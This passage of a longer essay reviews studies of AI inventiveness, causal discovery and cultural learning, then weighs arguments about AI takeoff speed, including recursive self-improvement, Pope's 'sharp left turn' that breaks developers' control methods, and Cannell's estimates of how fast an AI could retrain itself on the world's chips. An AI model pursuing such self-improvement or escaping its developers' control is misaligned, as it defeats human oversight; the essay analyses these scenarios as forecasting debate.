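Yiu and colleagues tested this with problems in which the usual tool was missing. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, participants could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot gives you a circle to trace. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The team tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The table shows the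 percentage of expected answers.

| | Which object goes best with the tool? | Which object solves the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 59 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for inventing tools. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate. The models also differed widely from each other, although all had learned mainly from text.

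Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, which couldn't have been in the models' training data, and added a second tempting but useless object to each. Someone without a hammer might be tempted by a screwdriver, for instance, but a saucepan works better. GPT-4o scored at least 12 points lower than a group of 100 British adults when it had to answer immediately. When prompted to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, about the same as the adults.

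Models do much worse at repurposing objects when they also have to identify the useful part. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) generated 14,000 household problems, such as opening a taped box with the edge of a key. Ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 18%, while Qwen3-32B, a much older and probably much smaller model, scored 26%. However, GPT-5.2 had also generated the problems and the answer key, and some of the answers marked wrong might work. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that models that can process images also do poorly at repurposing objects but improve with training.

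In all these tests, the model is told that it needs a new tool. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models would build one without being told to. In its game, a model has to open about ten locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a fragment of a machine. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, or combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces whichever key it needs.

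With ten doors, it takes 29 examinations on average to find all the keys, because the last few searches mostly turn up duplicates. Opening the doors takes another ten actions. The researchers allowed 20% more than this total, or 47 actions, so a model could win without the machine but might run out of actions. They split the chance of winning into parts:

chance of winning = C × R × E + G

C is the chance of collecting the right fragments, R is the chance of then building the machine, E is the chance of winning after building it, and G is the chance of winning without building it. If C were 0.9, R 0.5, E 0.8 and G 0.2, the model would win 56% of games.

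Larger models generally won more often, but they were often less likely to build the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the difference came from R, the step where a model has the parts and has to work out what to do with them. This is weaker evidence of a lack of inventiveness than it seems, because in some versions of the game searching for the keys takes fewer actions than building the machine, so a model that doesn't build it may have the better plan.

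### Finding out how a machine works

Children are also good at working out causes. In experiments that Yiu and colleagues describe, a virtual machine lit up when certain blocks were on it. Sometimes any one of these blocks was enough, and sometimes it took a combination. Four-year-olds experimented freely and worked out which blocks mattered. The researchers then described the children's observations to several language models, which failed to work out the rule. The machine was new and had a made-up vocabulary, so familiar facts about switches and lamps were no help. But a few of the models mentioned the researchers' published papers on such machines, so models can learn about even a made-up task once papers describing it are published.

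Later models failed in a more specific way. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models that chose their own tests could learn when any one of the blocks was enough to work the machine, but not when it needed all of them. Adults have a similar bias, while young children are more open to both possibilities.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to adults and newer models. Participants had to find out which of four objects mattered and whether the machine needed any one of these or all of them, which makes 32 possible explanations. Each test has two outcomes, so even the best test is only guaranteed to rule out half of the remaining explanations, and a perfect experimenter would usually need about five tests. The table shows how often each group found the complete answer.

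| | Machine needs all the right objects | Any right object works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In the study by Samiei and colleagues, GPT-5 did better than the average adult and, when it succeeded, used slightly fewer tests on the harder rule (10.4 against 11.2). The researchers emphasize that even strong models fell short of the best people on that rule, but they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The study included no children, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would match a four-year-old given the same choices.

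So the strongest of these models can now discover simple causes. That doesn't refute Yiu and colleagues' main claim that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images. GPT-5 also learned by reinforcement learning, so its success might come from the kind of training they thought was missing.

### Go without human games

The clearest case of a machine that learned without imitating people is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which is older than any of these models. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, learned from records of human games of the board game Go, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero the next year, and it started with only the rules and random moves.

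AlphaGo Zero's network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The program used these estimates to search ahead through possible continuations, which usually found better moves than the estimates alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's results and the final result of the game. This made the next search better, which improved the network again. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting human experts' moves but worse at winning.

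So a machine can surpass human knowledge without first learning it, at least in Go. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played. AlphaGo Zero also relied on human ideas, though not on human examples, because its designers supplied the rules and the search method.

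### Experience against imitation

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to apply this lesson much more widely. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A system trained to imitate the thinkers of a thousand years ago would explain physics as they did. Silver and Sutton want systems that act over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a person's heart rate or exam marks.

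AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, so most of its practice came from its own proofs rather than from human culture.

Sutton went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that language models imitate people without having goals of their own and get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He also denied that children learn mainly by imitation. Patel replied with Henrich's argument that no one can work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but regarded such copying as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that all animals share.

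Patel is more convincing than Sutton about what makes people different from other animals. Squirrels also learn by trial and error, and Isaac Strain's men in Panama went hungry even though their brains were very well suited to it. Sutton may still be right about how to build a machine that makes discoveries, because someone had to work out how to hunt seals before others could copy the method. Patel later wrote that imitation and trial and error aren't really alternatives, since imitation can make a system competent enough to start learning from its own attempts.

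Samiei and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that people learn more by acting than by watching. When the machine needed all the right objects, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified them, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. In a third group, people proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. The mismatch probably confused them, so comparisons with this group exaggerate how much people gain from seeing the results of their own choices.

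It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in 2025. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the untrained ones caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

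1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue's results suggest that the training mostly helped models find answers they could already reach occasionally. But later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that longer training produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Even finding rare answers more often can matter a great deal, since people often make discoveries by picking out a good idea from many bad ones.

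In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes language models as imitators of human text, further shaped by reinforcement learning and selection by commercial success. This makes them different from both a library and an animal, so neither comparison predicts their abilities very well.

### New mathematics and a disputed enzyme

Mathematics is a good place to look for discoveries by machines, because people can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. They also have to check whether the proof is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But GPT-5 had only done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that it had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

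A better candidate came a few months later, in January 2026, when the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another problem on Bloom's list more or less on their own. No one had found the same result in earlier publications, though there were similar results with similar proofs. The cultural technology view is compatible with this, because Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation allows some novelty, but the view predicts less as it allows for more novelty.

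On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A proof that passes the check establishes only the statement as someone wrote it in Lean. Mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement expresses the intended claim, and whether the result is new and interesting. They have had almost no time to do this for most of the manuscripts. If even a small fraction turn out to be correct and new, it will be hard to argue that language models only pass on what people already know.

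It can be harder to establish who discovered something in biology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude's contribution drew on those findings, some of the apparent discovery was transmission. An outsider can't tell from the result alone, because an enzyme works the same way whoever found it.

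### When people learn from machines

A machine's discovery becomes part of human culture only if people can learn it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, cite evidence that people now play Go better because of AlphaGo, and that chess grandmasters have learned ideas from an AI system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has had no such effect on human intuition; people use its predictions without learning how to make them.

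To study the difference, Brinkmann and colleagues paid 1,155 people to play a game in which they made ten moves through a network of linked nodes. Each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, so the team expected few players to find this strategy.

The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had learned the game by reinforcement learning on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. They then recorded their own moves for the next generation. Every network was new, so nobody could memorize a route.

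In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The other 15 groups had machines in the first generation only. In nine of them, people in every later generation used the strategy, while the other six learned it but then lost it. Across later generations, people in the groups that had started with machines scored about 309 points more on average than people in the groups without them. Their lead shrank from 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the last, as one would expect if some of the skill is lost each time people copy it. Between 30% and 50% of players in each of these generations could also explain the strategy in words, so many of them were not only copying moves.

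The team had designed the game so that machines would find the strategy easily and people could understand it afterwards. Their result shows that machine discoveries can last in human groups, but it doesn't show that most will. In a computer simulation, the advantage of having machines disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the most successful player. People need to see that a discovery is better before they pick it up, and new ideas in science or politics seldom have a score that would show this.

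### Machines that learn from machines

The same condition matters when machines learn from each other. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, studied it in very simple agents, each a single artificial neuron with two inputs. The inputs are mixtures of two hidden signals, and the agent adjusts the weight it gives each input until its output follows one of the signals. One signal is easier to find because it has more extreme values. Out of 100 agents learning alone, about 70 found the easy signal and 30 the hard one.

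Cox and Adams then let each agent alternate at random between learning alone and copying another agent's output. The whole population settled on the easy signal, even if some agents had started with the hard one. To change this, the researchers declared the hard signal more useful and multiplied the speed of copying by a factor they call Light:

Light = a × cos(φ)^b

Here φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the weights that follow the hard signal, a sets the strength of the effect, and b sets its selectivity. With a at 2 and b at 5.5, a teacher that follows the hard signal has a Light of 2, one halfway between the two signals has a Light of 0.3, and one that follows the easy signal has a Light of 0. Under these settings, a single agent that had found the hard signal led the other 99 to follow it too.

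The formula explains most of this result, which Cox and Adams find surprising. The 99 agents have almost no influence on each other at first, so the only effective teacher is the agent with the hard signal. Cox and Adams conclude that learning selectively from successful agents matters more for cumulative culture than copying accurately. The model shows that selection can overcome a large majority, but the researchers decided in advance which solution was better and built that judgement into the copying. It also doesn't show cumulative culture in the strict sense, because almost a third of the agents could find the hard signal on their own.

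Jonathan Cook and colleagues came closer in 2024 with *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to remember sequences, visit coloured goals in the right order or plan short routes between cities. In one version, the networks' parameters stayed fixed after training, and each agent kept what it learned about a new problem only in a temporary memory. It attempted the problem several times, could watch a member of the previous generation during some attempts, and finally performed alone. In another version, each generation consisted of new networks trained from scratch. They could often watch their predecessors at first, but less and less as training went on.

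Both versions did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. The agents improved over generations only if their training balanced copying with exploring for themselves. If the demonstrators in training were too reliable, the agents learned to follow others and explored too little. This resembles human cumulative culture more than Cox and Adams's model does, because later generations reached results that a single learner with as much practice did not. But each task has a best possible score, so the experiment can't show whether machine culture could be open-ended.

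Language models may lack a more basic ability, which is to direct their own learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that a model learns essentially nothing after its release. To teach it more, engineers have to choose new data, decide how to train on it and build another version. A toddler with a new toy decides for herself how to learn about it. She may try things at random, watch another child or ask for help, switching between these as she likes.

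Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into observation and action. Learning by observation makes good use of large amounts of data, but it provides no way to choose what to observe next and makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences. Learning by action can find new solutions, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it takes a huge number of attempts and needs a clear measure of success. They propose a third component that would switch between the two, and suggest developing it through a process like evolution.

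Their claim is true of most models' parameters, which stay fixed after release. But a model can still use what it reads during a conversation, and an agent can save notes for later. Cook's first version shows that fixed networks can pass on knowledge in a similar way. Engineers also train new models on text from older ones, so knowledge already moves between generations of models, though people choose much of what to keep. A program that checks proofs or runs code can make some of those choices, but only for problems whose answers it can check.

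## Arguments from human evolution to the speed of AI progress

AI progress could speed up a great deal if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Nobody has seen this happen in full, so people look for a precedent in human evolution, in which one family of apes came to build cities and spacecraft. They disagree about whether this precedent is evidence for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, days or even hours.

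### A modest change with enormous effects

The argument from brains runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains closely resemble those of other apes, with about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee's.
2. People can do vastly more than apes.
3. So a modest change to a mind can produce an enormous gain in ability.
4. AI developers may make a change of this kind without expecting it.

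The conclusion is that AI could improve very suddenly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of this way of thinking. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement a mind gets from each improvement it makes to itself. He calls this return k, after the number in nuclear physics that tells how many new neutrons one neutron leads to. If the first improvement has size 1, the next has size k, the next k², and so on. When k is below 1, the total is:

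1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total gain is twice the first gain, and if k is 0.9, it is ten times the first gain. If k stays at 1 or more, the gains continue until some needed resource runs out.

How long each round takes also matters. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

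Yudkowsky describes one view on which k is well below 1, because each further gain takes exponentially more work, and another on which it is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. He favours a k far above 1 and cites the fossil record. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, *Homo sapiens* should have taken perhaps ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, but it did not. He adds that people developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, which an AI might be able to do.

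The dates fit the argument reasonably well. About 1.5 million years separate the *Australopithecus* of 3.3 million years ago from early *Homo erectus*, and another 1.5 million separate early *Homo erectus* from early *Homo sapiens*. But the two steps needn't have been equally difficult just because they took the same time. If culture made larger brains more useful, as in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, selection for them may have been stronger in the second period. Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument oversimplified.

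The step from the first two premises to the third is a bigger problem. The people who can do vastly more than apes have schools, books and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Early *Homo sapiens* had brains as large as ours, yet the species went nearly 300,000 years without farming. So the change in the brain didn't produce most of the difference by itself, although it may have made the rest possible.

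### Sutskever's plot

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. He then showed a plot of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Mammals in general lie near one line, but human ancestors and their close relatives lie on a steeper one. Sutskever took the steeper slope as a precedent for finding a new way to scale AI.

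On a log-log plot of brain mass against body mass, the slope of a line is the exponent that relates the two. If body mass rose from 40 to 60 kilograms while brain mass tripled, the slope would be ln 3/ln 1.5, or about 2.7, compared with roughly 0.75 for mammals in general. If brain mass always scaled with body mass this way, someone weighing 90 kilograms would have a brain three times as large as someone weighing 60, which is obviously false. The line is steep because brains grew over time while bodies changed much less.

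The plot therefore doesn't show a new rule for building brains, and the human brain has close to the number of neurons one would expect in a large primate. The plot also doesn't measure ability, so it can't show how much the extra brain tissue improved it. Sutskever's conclusion was modest, though, and when he spoke, developers had already found something else to scale, reinforcement learning for reasoning.

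### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the argument from brains in 2018. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reply at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. He argued that natural selection selected chimpanzees' ancestors for surviving and reproducing as apes, which depends very little on technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have failed to spread through the population. Once such abilities began to help with survival and reproduction, our ancestors improved at them quickly.

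AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If they make each simple improvement as it becomes available, no simple improvement with a huge effect should remain. Unlike a chimpanzee, a system halfway to human ability would then already be able to help with research.

This reply depends on two questions that the post discusses. Are there simple changes to chimpanzees that would make them much better at accumulating culture? And will people keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to AI? The post's author put the chance of "no" at 50% for the first and 70% for the second. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one answer is "no" is:

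1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

One reader argued that this should favour Yudkowsky. Another, commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thought the answer to the first question was obviously "yes", since humans evolved somehow, and that the important question was whether developers would miss similar changes.

Kliesch's proposal about helpless babies is an example of a simple change. If he is right, a baby that walks later will learn more from other people. Apes raised by people are evidence that a better upbringing isn't enough to give an ape human abilities, but this evidence can't show how large an inherited change is also needed.

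The history of AI partly answers the second question. For about two years, developers made their largest language models too big for the amount of text they used, although the fix was simple. Training models to reason was a larger change, and Epoch AI estimates that it gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. So developers can miss valuable changes for a while, but the gains from these changes were far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a scientist.

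### Culture as a gain that comes once

Quintin Pope gives a different explanation for the human leap. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues against a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's general ability that also breaks the methods developers use to control it. The part of his argument that concerns speed is:

1. A brain learns far faster than its species evolves, but in most animals death wipes out what it has learned.
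2. Human culture lets some of that learning survive.
3. Saving this learning explains why human abilities suddenly grew so fast.
4. AI training doesn't waste learning on anything like this scale.

So the human leap gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI.

Pope also estimates how much faster culture advances than evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, during which evolution changes the species' genes once. If culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

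This estimate treats one adjustment to a brain as equal to one generation of evolution, which is only a guess. Taken literally, it implies that 20 years of culture equal two million years of evolution, which makes the long delay before farming hard to explain. Perhaps early groups kept far less than one ten-thousandth of what they learned, or spent most of their effort replacing skills that others had forgotten, as in Henrich's model. In either case, having some culture wasn't enough for rapid progress.

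The fourth premise is easier to check. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each also uses far more computation than the last. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took this fraction of the newest model's computation:

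1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

Even perfect reuse of earlier models' training would add only about 11% to a new model's training. The waste would matter more if models stopped growing. After ten models of equal size, perfect reuse would give the next one eleven times as much training as it could get alone.

Pope thinks AI systems could still cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or gathering new training data for themselves. But he expects a less abrupt change than the one culture caused, because neither activity would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than the one before it.

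### Were other animals' channels full?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that Pope's first premise is wrong about the biology. Animals pass on more than genes. Their young learn by watching them, receive useful microbes and chemical signals from them, and inherit structures such as beaver dams. If simply passing on more learning could produce a human-sized leap, it is surprising that only one of the many species with ways of doing so made that leap.

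Pope replied that these channels are full. Young animals get roughly the same amount from their elders in every generation, so they start with a fixed advantage that doesn't grow. In people, the amount keeps growing. The difference is easier to see in two simple formulas for what a species knows after n generations:

With a full channel: knowledge = g × n + s

With growing culture: knowledge = (g + c) × n

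Here g is the knowledge that evolution adds in each generation, s is the fixed amount that the young learn from their elders in one species, and c is the amount that culture adds in each generation in the other. If g is 1, s is 1,000 and c is 100, both species know the same amount after ten generations. After a thousand generations, the species with growing culture knows about 50 times as much as the other.

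Kulveit answered that nobody has shown the channels to be full. Animals could perhaps learn much more by watching, but have too little worth learning or lack a good way to encode it. He compared this to an old telephone line, which can carry far more information than a voice call uses. A modem lets people use the rest, and the improvement is sudden because the line is already in place. Language may have similarly made use of spare capacity in channels that already existed.

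Animal experiments give some support to each of them. Homing pigeons' routes improve only until they are nearly straight, which looks like a fixed advantage. But the Zambian chimpanzees failed for months to work out the peanut box, then learned to use it from a trained companion. They could evidently learn more from each other than their groups normally offered.

In Henrich's model, skills start to build up once copying is accurate enough for the size of the population, so a gradual improvement in memory or teaching could have suddenly started rapid growth, without any single invention. If AI systems' ability to build on each other's work has a similar threshold, AI progress could still speed up suddenly even if Pope's explanation of the human leap is largely right.

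### Whether the human leap is evidence at all

Pope argues that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI's speed at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this standard would rule out most arguments from history. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he asks us to imagine that civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years. He argues that we would surely take that as a sign that AI would develop gradually too, so the actual leap must be some evidence about AI's speed.

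Pope replied with probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the idea that powerful learning systems generally go through sudden leaps. The human leap is strong evidence for this only if it would otherwise have been unlikely. If its chance would otherwise have been 1%, Bayes' rule raises the 20% to:

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 96%

But Pope thinks culture made the human leap nearly certain whether or not other learning systems leap. If the probability of a human leap without leaps in other systems is 100% instead of 1%, the answer stays at 20%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how confident we should be in Pope's explanation. Kulveit's objections and the delay before farming are good reasons not to be certain. If the probability is 50%, the answer is 33%, and the human case would be weak evidence for sudden leaps.

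Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems doing AI research would be much like people working out how to teach other people. If an AI could do a human researcher's job, developers could run many copies at high speed, and progress might become orders of magnitude faster. If the whole change took only a few years, it would hardly matter that AI had automated tasks gradually. Pope agrees that this could be fast, but denies that we can infer how fast from human evolution, since people never redesigned their own brains.

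### An ordinary brain with language

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, also thinks the human leap can't happen twice. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argues:

1. The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain that learns in much the same way as others.
2. Its greater size and longer childhood gave it about ten times as much learning as an ape's brain gets.
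3. This was enough for language, which lets people share thoughts and build on them.
4. A species can make this transition only once, and AI has already acquired language from us.

The tenfold figure combines a brain three times as large, a childhood three times as long and some smaller changes. The childhood estimate looks too high. Chimpanzee females usually have their first baby at about 14, and women in foraging societies at about 19, so by that measure our childhood is only about 1.4 times as long. Multiplying this by 2.5, the ratio of human to chimpanzee cortical neurons, gives a factor of about 3.5. The argument might still hold with a smaller factor, but only if a modest increase was enough to make language possible. That condition is close to Yudkowsky's claim that modest changes can have enormous effects.

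Cannell calls language a one-time transition because nothing is more general than a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. But that generality assumes unlimited time and memory. A laptop and a data centre can run the same programs in principle, though the data centre is far more useful for designing aircraft. Having language therefore doesn't limit how much a mind could gain from more speed or memory.

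The first premise is also disputed. Cannell had set out his view of the brain in an earlier essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. One reader objected that the same regions specialise in the same tasks in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces, and that some mammals can do complicated things soon after birth. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a compromise by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, in which one part of the brain can learn almost anything and a second, mostly inherited part sets the goals and rewards that determine what the first learns. An ape and a child might then have similar learning machinery but pay attention to different things, as Tomasello would expect.

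### Why culture doesn't settle the question of architecture

Cannell and Pope both use the importance of culture to argue against large surprises from new AI designs. A discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, shows why this doesn't follow automatically. In a 2020 post, Alex Zhu argued that language accounts for most of what sets people apart and probably didn't require a much more complex brain. A commenter replied that there are three separate questions:

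- How different are human brains from other brains?
- How much does that difference matter?
- How much does better architecture, meaning a better basic design, matter for AI?

If the difference in design between human brains and those of other primates had large effects, architecture probably matters a lot for AI. Given that the effects were large, the smaller the difference was, the smaller the change in an AI's design that might bring a similar gain. Evidence that human brains are ordinary primate brains could therefore make sudden progress from a new design more likely.

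Zhu answered that language could be very important without much of a change in architecture, because general learning ability and a culture full of examples might do most of the work. This is possible too. "Culture mattered most" is compatible with at least three histories:

- A small inherited change, such as more interest in other people, made culture possible. AI might then need a similar change in design.
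- A larger brain made culture possible. The lesson for AI would be to increase size.
- Human ancestors already had good enough brains and eventually invented language. In that case, better training data would matter most.

In the two-by-two table of brain and upbringing, culture can add most of the points when it is added after the human brain, even though the same culture adds few points to an ape brain. To learn about architecture, we need to know what the ape brain lacks.

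### Copying and sharing what a network has learned

A person needs about twenty years to learn what an adult is expected to know. A developer can copy a trained network's parameters exactly in far less time. In Henrich's formula, this reduces α, the skill lost in copying, to zero. Average skill then changes in each generation by:

β(0.577 + ln N)

The gain per generation is positive even for a single learner, so a population of AI systems has no minimum size below which it loses its skills. But adding copies still brings diminishing returns, and going from a thousand copies to a million only roughly doubles the gain.

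Copying a network is also easier than combining what different copies have learned. If one copy learns chemistry and another learns law, adding their parameters won't reliably produce a network that is good at both subjects. Copies can share what they learn during training, when thousands of chips process different text and average the adjustments they calculate. Once copies have learned very different things, engineers usually have to train a new model on examples from each.

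Pope's claim that AI has already made the gain from culture is weakest when it comes to keeping what models learn in use. Kulveit pointed out that if you explain something new to GPT-4, that information is gone when you open a new conversation. Most models' parameters still don't change after release, so a lot of what they work out in use is lost unless someone saves it, in much the same way that a person's learning is lost at death.

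The possible gain from lasting memory is probably much smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000. Suppose a model reads as much text in a month of use as it did in all its training. Remembering everything it read for a year would add 12 times its original training data, though much of this would repeat what it already knew. Lasting memory could therefore make AI systems considerably more useful without causing a leap as large as the one humans made. However, the amount of text doesn't measure the value of what a model learns, and one new method can save other copies a lot of work.

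### How fast an AI could retrain

Cannell also tried to calculate how fast an AI could repeatedly improve itself. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he assumes that the AI has to train a new model for each round. He estimates that training a human-level model takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and suggests that each further level might take ten times as many.

He estimated that the world had under a million suitable chips in 2023, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Companies have bought far more since then, so the table shows how long a training run would take both with all of those chips and with ten times as many.

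| Operations needed | One million chips | Ten million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 116 days | 12 days |

If reaching human level takes 10²⁶ operations, the next level takes 10²⁷, which would take more than a week on all the chips Cannell counted. He says an AI might climb three levels in a week if human level takes only 10²⁴, but his own figures give about 13 days. In practice, an AI would struggle to get more than a small share of the world's chips, and chips in different places work together less efficiently.

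Cannell's limit is a good argument against a takeoff within hours in 2023, but it weakens as companies buy more chips. It also applies only to improvements that need a complete new training run. An AI could instead improve an existing model with more reinforcement learning or better tools, which can take much less computation.

Cannell also expects no sudden, very large gain in software efficiency, because evolution and AI researchers have both explored many designs and arrived at neural networks. But training has become much more efficient since he wrote. If the computation needed for a given ability has fallen sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it has fallen about 530-fold (6^3.5) in three and a half years. The estimate is very uncertain and includes gains from better data. It supports Cannell's view that progress is mostly smooth, but also suggests that software had plenty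 of room to improve.

### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

It is tempting to test all these arguments by asking how much of a company's research AI now does. But the share of work that AI does isn't the same as the increase in speed. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project becomes this many times as fast:

1/(0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6

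Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be at most five times as fast. Waiting for experiments to run may also take up much of the time, and writing code faster doesn't shorten that wait.

People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, gave 16 experienced developers 246 programming tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is little guide to their present value. It does show why a company's survey of its own staff is weak evidence about speed.

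The predictions also cover how the speed-up changes over time. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency requires x times as much research as the one before. Each doubling lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes x/2 times as long.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and x is 1.5, the next ones take 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into four years, so in reality some other limit would have to stop the process. If x is 2.5, the first three doublings take 12, 15 and 18.75 months, and progress slows down. A value of x below 2 corresponds to Yudkowsky's k above 1. Both companies could report the same speed-up from AI in the first year, so estimating x requires data on several doublings.

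Christiano expected AI to become useful for research well before it could replace researchers, and AI's recent work in mathematics fits this prediction. In about a year, AI went from finding published solutions to Erdős problems to writing hundreds of manuscripts for mathematicians to check. This was very fast by human standards, but it wasn't a single jump from useless to superhuman.

Cannell counts every year without a takeoff as evidence that one won't happen. This is evidence against anyone who expected a takeoff with the models of those years. It is only weak evidence against someone who expects one once AI can do nearly all of a research team's work, because that person and Cannell would both expect no takeoff before then. If the time between doublings suddenly fell from months to days, that would be strong evidence against Pope's view, especially if it happened when models became able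 to keep and share what they learn during use.
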